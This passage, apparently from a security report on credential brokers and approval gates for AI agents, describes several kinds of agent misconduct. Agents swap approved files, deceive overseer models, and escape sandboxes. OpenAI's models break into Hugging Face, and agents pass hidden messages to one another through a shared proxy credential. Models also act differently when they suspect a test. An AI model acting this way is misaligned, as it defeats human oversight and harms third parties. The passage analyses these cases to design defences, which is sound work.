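An agent doesn't have to persuade anyone if it can get approval for a harmless action and then carry out a different one. Jing's early versions allowed this because an approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run, so the agent could change the file afterwards. In two of seven tests, the altered file deleted a decoy.

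The gate now records a fingerprint of the file's exact bytes, and the executor computes it again just before running the file. Adding the executor's check raised the blocking rate for tampering attempts from 61.3% to 90.3%. Another early version let an agent reuse an approval. The executor now marks each approval as used, which raised the blocking rate for reuse attempts from 77.8% to 100%.

European banks already follow a similar rule. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, point out that the code a customer enters to approve an online payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, and stops working if either changes. They checked whether software for building agents gives the same protection. Of the eight approval mechanisms they could test for this, three tied the approval to the action that ran, one did so partly, and four allowed the action to change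 after approval.

Even an approval that exactly matches a command can omit effects of the workflow that the command starts, as Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Approval Laundering*. Applying the "ready" label that triggers a release would be one such command.

### A language model as the judge

The gate in Claude Code runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then uses slower reasoning to reconsider whatever the quick check flagged. In Anthropic's early tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, which is low enough for people to leave it on. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions.

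In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the approver took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The approver never saw the agent's prose. Withholding that prose prevents the agent from persuading the approver, but the approver can still read too much into what the user said.

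A judge that talks to the agent is in a weaker position. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) put pairs of models in three oversight settings: a privacy review, a code review and a review of research methods. They instructed one agent to use persuasion, deception or threats to get approval for something that deserved rejection. The other agent, the overseer, checked the request against a written policy or similar document. In conversations where the first agent tried its assigned method, persuasion raised the overseers' approval rate by about 18 percentage points and deception by about 36. Threats had smaller and less consistent effects.

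Some of the increase comes from extra attempts. An agent told to influence the overseer could continue after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended with the first decision. The result is still informative, because any agent that may resubmit a request has the same advantage. The overseers weren't the strongest models of late 2026, so a newer one might do better.

Designers can learn more from how the deception worked than from the size of its effect. In the code reviews, agents often won approval with statements about how the software would be deployed, which they had no way of knowing, and the overseers repeated these statements as fact. The overseers were much better at resisting pressure. When they rejected a request after a threat, they identified the coercion 80% of the time. An approver that resists threats may still accept a confident false claim that it can't check.

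The remedy is to have trusted software, rather than the agent, describe the action to the approver. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 current models as approvers, first with the agent's own account of an action and then with a card that trusted software generated from the request itself. The share of attacks the models caught rose from 30% to 98%. In one example, the agent's account of an email left out a recipient whom the user had never mentioned. All 15 models approved the email based on that account and refused it when the card listed both recipients. With the card, the models also refused 16% of harmless but similar requests, mostly because of placeholder text in the test materials.

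### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The earlier account of the product put the figure at 93%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. More tellingly, the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work. They may often do so because they dislike the approach rather than because it is unsafe, but they evidently read the plans.

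To find out what people miss, researchers have to include requests that should be refused. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day that included seven actions nobody had asked for.

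| Study | What the approver had to go on | Unwanted requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A prompt showing the command | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description | 55.0% |
| | The exact details of the action | 43.3% |
| | Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% |
| | The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% |
| Yan | A prompt for every action | 40.3% |
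| | Prompts only for actions that a model had flagged | 46.1% |
| | Prompts for actions that the person's own rules marked "ask" | 66.8% |

The studies used different people and different requests, so the rows are comparable only within a study. Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also wants customers to adopt the automatic gate that did better in this test, blocking 89% of the same commands. The trend within the test is harder to dismiss, as testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although people who click quickly may also get through more prompts.

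Fatigue can't explain much of what Hossain and colleagues found, because their volunteers made only 12 decisions. Some of the unsafe requests were recognisable from their own details, but two thirds could be recognised as violations only from earlier steps. In one of these, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, so a person who sees only the last step has no reason to object.

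More information helped, but the median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the short description to 33 seconds with the arranged facts, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The benefit of arranging them is uncertain because the statistical interval for the difference from the plain log includes zero. The arrangement also depends on software that records what the agent did without relying on the agent's account. In a separate test, this software detected 89.2% of the violations, and a reviewer would have seen no warning about the rest.

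In Yan's study, participants who could write their own rules in advance chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the hard cases came back to them. They then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. But Yan labeled actions "unwanted" based on the assigned task. At least 84% of each group approved one of these actions, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, and some participants may have liked the idea.

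Approval fatigue also has consequences outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent. When a software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended limit.

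CB4A has several countermeasures. It limits how many approvals an agent can request in a given period, flags changes in the pattern of requests, and makes the approver pause after a run of approvals. It occasionally presents a harmless request as suspicious to check that the approver is paying attention. It sends requests to the team responsible for the agent, who know what it is for, instead of to a general queue. Hartman gives no measurements of how well these measures work, and concedes that technical controls can't fully solve the problem.

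Limits on approval requests may not be enough. Kodathala and colleagues were able to check seven agent frameworks for a limit on the number of approval requests within a run, and found none. Their own design has one, yet an agent that flooded a simulated approver with requests still succeeded between 45% and 60% of the time. The simulation is weak evidence of how often real people would give in, but it suggests that an organisation should reserve human approval for a few consequential decisions and use fixed rules to refuse as much of the rest as possible.

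### Agents that approve one another

If people are too slow or too tired to review an agent's requests, an organisation may have a second agent approve them. This resembles separation of duties, which protects an organisation only if the person who proposes an action can't control the person who approves it. But an agent can often write to its approver, and in some systems it can create the approver or choose among several.

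A version of this problem arises in Claude Code when an agent delegates work to a helper. The first agent's instructions look like user messages to the gate that monitors the helper, so everything in them seems authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the handover, while it is still identifiable as the agent's own. Another check reviews the helper's actions after it finishes, in case the helper was misled by something it read, but this only adds a warning.

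Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, describes a new Anthropic agent that can approve proposed code changes under a policy file that the customer writes. Mawer thinks the idea is sound but objects that the permissive starter policy leaves the files that steer a customer's agents unguarded. A change to those files could alter how other agents behave, possibly including the ones that write the next change. Mawer recommends letting a model add reviewers but never remove them. Then, even if an agent fools the model, its change still needs every review it would have needed without the model.

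How much a second approver helps depends on whether it notices what the first one missed:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If two approvers each miss 11% of dangerous requests and their mistakes are independent, only 1.2% of dangerous requests get past both. If the same false statements fool both approvers, 11% still get through. Two copies of one model reading the same text may come close to that 11%.

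Anthropic's test with paid testers is a real example, although the second approver was a person. The automatic gate missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers approved 110 of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A useful second approver therefore needs evidence from another source. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case in which two agents rightly distrusted an email sent in their owner's name. To check, they asked whoever was using the owner's chat account to confirm that they were the owner, although that person could have been an intruder. The agents agreed with each other, but neither had consulted an independent source.

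Vinay Thakker, the technology chief of KloudStax, suggests a stricter division in an interview with Help Net Security (Zorz, 2026, *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*). An agent that manages a company's infrastructure may propose a change, but applying it requires a separate permission and the same review as a person's change. If the company has handed that review to another agent, it must also make sure the first agent can't choose the reviewer or supply all of its evidence.

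## Exploiting the broker or going around it

An approver can refuse only the requests that reach it, however good its evidence. Premise 2 requires every privileged action to pass through the broker, and premise 5 requires the broker's software to meet its specification. An agent can defeat premise 2 by finding another route and premise 5 by exploiting a flaw in the software, and OpenAI's models did both in July 2026.

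### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well two models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research prototype that the company never intended to release. To measure the most they could do, OpenAI made them less likely to refuse and left out the filters that its products use to block such work.

The test environment had no direct internet access. The models could install software only through a package proxy, a program that fetches packages from public collections and keeps copies of them. OpenAI ran the proxy itself, using a product called Artifactory.

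OpenAI (2026) reports that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions to the test, and they broke into its production systems to get them. They also used other people's credentials that they had found in public places.

| Component | What the models gained | Outcome |
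|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package proxy | The proxy's network access | Internet access from a closed test environment |
| Accounts on four other services | The account holders' rights | The models used two accounts in the attack and only read from the other two |
| Hugging Face's production systems | Control of some machines, and credentials for internal services | Access to internal datasets and to solutions for the test |

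Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before anyone at the company knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models or datasets, and it checked that its published software was clean.

In its later technical report, OpenAI dates the models' internet access to 8 July and the break-in at Hugging Face to 11–13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July. It had received earlier warnings. An alert on 27 June led staff to the tests, but they decided that stopping them wasn't necessary. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained an administrator's rights over the proxy. OpenAI replaced the proxy and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the models reached the internet through a different flaw the next day.

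Like the agent at PocketOS, the models were trying to finish a task, not following a planted instruction, but they were far better at finding a way to do it. The task was to attack software, and OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse it. The incident therefore shows what an agent can do to a boundary, but it is little evidence of how often an ordinary coding or triage agent would try. It may not have been the only such case. Willison (2026) links to a report by Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public collection of software packages, in May.

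### What separation would have limited

The package proxy controlled network access much as a credential broker controls keys. It could reach places that the models couldn't, and it was supposed to do so only to fetch packages. When its software failed, premise 2 failed too, because the proxy was the boundary. Moving every secret out of the test environment would not have prevented this, since the models could still exploit the proxy to use its connection.

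The credentials that OpenAI's models found are a harder problem than an organisation's own. An organisation can protect its own by keeping them out of the sandbox. Anthropic argues, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated", whatever the cause. The ones the models found belonged to strangers and had never been in OpenAI's sandbox or in any vault it controlled. The services accepted them from anyone who presented them, and the models' requests did not pass through any gate at OpenAI that could have refused them.

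Premise 1, that the agent can't reach a secret, therefore depends on premise 2 more than it first appears to. Even without a route to the internet, an agent can reach secrets that its own organisation has left exposed. A route to the internet also lets it reach secrets that anyone else has left exposed there.

Separation could have limited the damage at Hugging Face. The company reports that the intruder took control of machines in its data-processing system, collected credentials for its cloud services and clusters (groups of machines that run its software), and moved into several other clusters. Those machines process strangers' files, much as the OpenSSH child process reads strangers' messages, so a designer should expect to lose control of one eventually. If they had held no credentials, or only the ones needed for their own job, the intruder would have gained less access. Hugging Face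 doesn't say how much each credential covered, so it is impossible to tell how much less.

For the investigation, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, some of which referred to live credentials. Commercial models refused the work because the logs looked like an attack, so the company ran an openly available model on its own machines. It saw this as a benefit because the credentials in the logs never left its systems.

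### A boundary that nobody checked

An agent can also bypass an intended boundary without exploiting anything if that boundary is missing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet, although the instructions described a simulation with no internet access.

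Anthropic took a long time to find all four incidents. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. That search had missed a set of transcripts of sessions with internet access, including one from January that contained the fourth. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents as serious.

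For months, then, the people responsible believed in a boundary that didn't exist. The organisation with the triage agent could make the same mistake if it blocks direct calls to the hosting service and an administrator later opens a route for another program. A regular test that tries to reach the service from inside the agent's container, and raises an alarm if it succeeds, would catch a change that a written network policy wouldn't show. After its own incident, OpenAI plans to have its own agents repeatedly test whether the main security guarantees still hold, because production systems change quickly and several unrelated changes can together open a gap.

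### One package, many keys

A broker also attracts outside attackers because it holds keys for many services. The clearest example is LiteLLM, open-source software that lets programs call many companies' language models through a single interface. It can run as a library inside another program or as a central gateway that holds the keys for all those companies.

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public collection from which most Python programmers install software. Both versions contained credential-stealing code that searched every machine it ran on for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and environment variables. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a publishing token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company had been running Trivy in its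 automated build system. The stolen token let the attackers publish as LiteLLM.

The two accounts disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine, and counts over 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more plausible. It runs the index, and its own averages provide a check:

1,700 installs a minute × 40 minutes = 68,000

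1,700 installs a minute × 152 minutes ≈ 258,000

At the usual rate, there would be fewer than 119,000 malicious downloads in 40 minutes even if every installation had fetched a malicious version. Over the longer period, 119,000 downloads make up about 46% of installations. The number of victims is unknown and probably smaller than the number of downloads, since automated systems often download the same package many times.

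*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, concludes that the attacker compromised one package and "got the keys to everything." The post is right about the range of secrets at risk. But the official container version of LiteLLM's gateway, the closest thing here to a credential broker, was unaffected because it installs pinned versions of its dependencies and so never fetched the malicious ones. The incident is therefore good evidence that software which handles many keys can expose all of them at once, but weaker evidence about how well carefully maintained brokers resist attack.

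A rough calculation shows what an organisation gains and loses by putting its keys in one place. Suppose it has n agents with k keys each. In a given year, each agent's machine has a chance p of being compromised, and a broker that held all the keys would have a chance q. The expected number of stolen keys is

without a broker: n × k × p

with a broker: n × k × q

With 20 agents, four keys each, p = 5% and q = 1%, the organisation expects to lose four keys a year without a broker and 0.8 with one. If the machines fail independently, the chance of losing any keys falls from 64% to 1%. However, if the broker is compromised, the organisation loses all 80 keys on the same day, which would almost never happen without a broker. These numbers are invented, but in general a broker reduces the expected loss as long as it is harder to compromise than a typical agent's machine, while making it more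 likely that every key is lost at once.

The organisation can improve the worst case by running several brokers, each holding the keys to a few services. This helps only if the brokers don't fail together. Four copies of the same program may all install the same malicious update.

Delaying updates reduces that risk. PyPI suggests a "cooldown", such as refusing to install any version less than three days old. Three days would have been ample for LiteLLM and for telnyx, another package affected by the same campaign. Telnyx was exposed for 3 hours and 42 minutes. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends letting those through separately. LiteLLM and telnyx have also replaced their long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones.

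### Credentials inside the sandbox

A flaw in an agent's sandbox matters more if the sandbox contains credentials. Both sandbox flaws and credentials inside sandboxes have been reported in AgentCore, Amazon's service for hosting agents. Its Code Interpreter component runs code in a sandbox, and customers' programs can have it install packages there.

In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) disclosed that the function for installing packages didn't check its input properly. Five weeks later, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) disclosed a related flaw in the same function, which might let an authenticated user run any command in the sandbox. AWS fixed the flaw and credited researchers at BeyondTrust, which sells tools for controlling privileged access. AWS also advised customers who couldn't upgrade not to give the function any untrusted or model-generated text. A broker can't follow that advice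 when its normal input is model-generated requests from a planner, so its own checks have to be reliable.

AWS's July bulletin doesn't mention credentials, but BeyondTrust reports that AgentCore supplies them from within the small virtual machine where each agent or tool runs. An attacker would first need a particular AWS permission, but could then read the credentials of any role that AgentCore uses, without involving the agent or its model.

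The two reports show why a boundary's position matters as well as its strength. A virtual machine strongly isolates the agent's code from the rest of the cloud, but it doesn't separate that code from credentials inside the same machine. Anthropic's Managed Agents and GitHub's Agentic Workflows keep service credentials outside the sandbox, so an attacker who took control of it would still have to get through the proxy or the gateway.

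### How often models reach outside

Anthropic built a test called Siren to measure how often models use access that nobody gave them. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help them finish.

The test has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The bait may be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The task may sound urgent, but the instructions include neither an order to leave the sandbox nor permission to use what is outside it. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the flawed one to protect real systems.

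Siren distinguishes between reaching outside, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable justification. The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside or tried to in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used something without justification in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. But an agent that reaches outside in a quarter of scenarios will still find many of an organisation's mistakes, even if it rarely misuses what it finds.

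The percentages don't estimate what happens in ordinary use, because every scenario offered a way out and a reason to take it, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. A well-configured sandbox offers fewer opportunities than the test did, but a badly configured one might offer more tempting ones.

Models may also behave better because they suspect a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses separate behavioural audits in which reviewers used interpretability tools to look for signs that a model believed it was being tested and acted on that belief. Such signs appeared in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic has given little or no estimate of how this changes the models' behaviour. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the improvement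 on tests like Siren would carry over to real work.

In the UK AI Security Institute's security tests, which deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Some affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both the Institute and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they realised they were in a test.

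Behaviour outside such tests also gives reasons for caution, because withholding a credential from an agent doesn't ensure that the agent can't get it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that earlier versions of that model obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging services, source code and Anthropic's own API. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low severity.

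Anthropic reduced models' attempts to reach outside their sandbox by 68% to 96%, depending on the model, by telling them what kind of sandbox they were in, what they could access, and that they should stop and report when they lacked permission. It also gave them a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox and used its automatic gate to check their commands. With all these measures, unjustified use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models.

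These measures take little effort, so an organisation should use them, but the instructions still work only if the planner follows them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while wider access and greater ability keep increasing the possible damage. A misuse rate of 1% is much less reassuring for an agent that can break into another company than for one that can only add labels.

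### A smaller trusted computing base

OpenAI's claim that its models had no internet access depended on every component that could have given them access, including the package proxy. These components were all part of the claim's trusted computing base. An organisation can identify the trusted computing base for its own claim by asking, for each component, whether the claim would still hold if an attacker controlled it.

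If the claim is that the triage agent can only add labels, the trusted computing base includes the gate, the executor, the vault, the firewall, the operating systems they run on, the hosting service's token checks and every outside package that the broker installs. The planner isn't part of it, because the broker will refuse any request it makes except to add a label. The harness isn't either, provided it holds no secrets and has no way out except through the broker.

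A fault in any one of these components could break the claim. If there are n of them and each has an independent chance f of a serious fault, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

This is about 18% with ten components and f = 2%, and less than 10% with five. Real components differ greatly in size and quality, but removing one always helps if nothing else has to take over its work.

The package proxy could have been simpler. A test that needs a known set of packages can get them from a read-only collection copied in beforehand, which needs no outside connection that an agent could exploit. But the agent can't install packages that nobody thought to include, and tests of open-ended work tend to need some of those. OpenAI now plans to isolate, restrict or replace the services that untrusted model code can reach. Its riskiest workloads will have no direct or indirect internet access, apart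 from a service that supplies cached pages where a task requires them.

An organisation can also keep a component and obtain stronger evidence that it works. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that uses capabilities. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what each program may do with memory and devices. seL4 has a computer-checked mathematical proof that its code behaves as its specification says, which rules out whole classes of errors that testing can easily miss.

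On such a kernel, a broker's designer could put the gate, the vault and the part that reads the planner's requests in separate compartments, and give each only the capabilities it needs. An intruder who took over the part that reads requests would then need another flaw to get into the vault. CB4A makes the same division between deciding and delivering, but the kernel would give a much stronger guarantee that the compartments stay separate.

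The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as described, and it covers the kernel but not the programs that run on it, so it would not have covered a program like OpenAI's package proxy. A verified kernel would have let the proxy use the network, because that was the proxy's job, and would not have stopped the models from misusing the proxy. A kernel also enforces whatever configuration it receives, so if an administrator mistakenly gives the agent a capability for the network, seL4 will let the agent use it. A verified kernel is most useful under a broker small enough for its own code to get similar scrutiny, perhaps one that only adds labels.

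### Layers that fail separately

Because any component may have an undiscovered flaw, OpenAI concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust." It plans to run high-risk model code in virtual machines with two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. It also wants to prevent workloads and compromised services from changing the network rules that apply to them.

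Layers work in the opposite way from components in the trusted computing base. With components, one fault is enough to break the claim. With layers that each block the same action, an agent has to get through all of them. Let a and b be the chances that an agent gets through each of two layers, and let c be the chance of a shared fault that defeats both. Outside that shared fault, assume the layers fail independently. The agent's chance of getting out is then

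c + (1 − c)ab

If a and b are both 5% and the layers share nothing, the chance is 0.25%. A shared fault with a 1% chance raises the total to about 1.2%, so it accounts for most of the remaining risk. Strengthening either layer would then help very little. An organisation does better to look for what the layers share, such as an administrator's account that controls both firewalls or a single program that supplies both sets of rules.

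For the triage agent, the broker could refuse deletions, and the hosting service could also give the broker a token that can't delete. The broker's rules and the token's scope depend on different software at different organisations, so if the agent exploits the broker, the hosting service will still refuse the deletion. These two protections are less independent if the broker also holds an administrator's token for obtaining narrower ones, because an agent that controls the broker might use the administrator's token directly.

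Some security layers add to the trusted computing base instead of protecting it. LiteLLM used Trivy to make its software safer, but Trivy ran where it could expose the token for publishing that software. An organisation that installs a scanner, a monitor or a second gate should therefore give it as few rights as possible. A scanner, for example, doesn't need permission to publish the code it checks.

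Detection also needs to be independent. The models got into Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day. OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning action. Staff must then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour is far better than the 11 days between the models' first internet access and OpenAI's discovery, but it still leaves time for a lot of automated activity.

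### Credentials for each workload, decoys and stray secrets

OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for the package proxy. Agents on unrelated tasks used it to leave messages for one another on the proxy. They did not need to exploit a flaw to do this, because the credential let them all write to the same place. Agents also exploited a flaw in the proxy to gain administrator rights with the shared credential.

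If each workload has its own credential, the proxy can give it a separate space, record what it did, and cut it off without stopping the others. An agent that takes over one workload gets only that workload's rights. Separate credentials limit what each workload can do when the proxy works properly, but they can't make up for a flaw in the proxy. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way to exchange messages through the proxy, and they had reached the internet.

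An organisation can also plant decoy credentials, which look like ordinary keys but grant no access. The service raises an alarm if anyone presents one. False alarms should be rare because no legitimate program has a reason to use a decoy. OpenAI's plan includes "deception-based tripwires", a broader category that includes decoy credentials.

A decoy works best if there are no real keys beside it. Suppose an agent searches a machine that contains m usable keys and d decoys, and it picks one at random. The chance that it uses a decoy first is

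d / (d + m)

With one forgotten key and four decoys, the agent tries a decoy first and sets off the alarm 80% of the time. In the other 20%, it uses the working key first, which would have been enough to delete the database at PocketOS. If the organisation finds and cancels the forgotten key, only decoys remain. Decoys also can't detect an agent that exploits a flaw without using a credential, and a model may avoid a decoy that it recognises as part of a test.

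Removing stray secrets is therefore more valuable than surrounding them with traps, though it takes continual work. After a compromise, the organisation has to assume that every secret on the affected machine has been stolen. LiteLLM told users who had installed a malicious version to replace every credential on the system, including database passwords and cloud keys. Users with no long-lived secrets on their machines would have had much less to replace.

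None of this removes secrets that other people have published. OpenAI has been notifying the owners of the services whose accounts its models entered, but only the service that issued a key can cancel it. That service could also avoid the problem from the start by issuing tokens tied to a private key.
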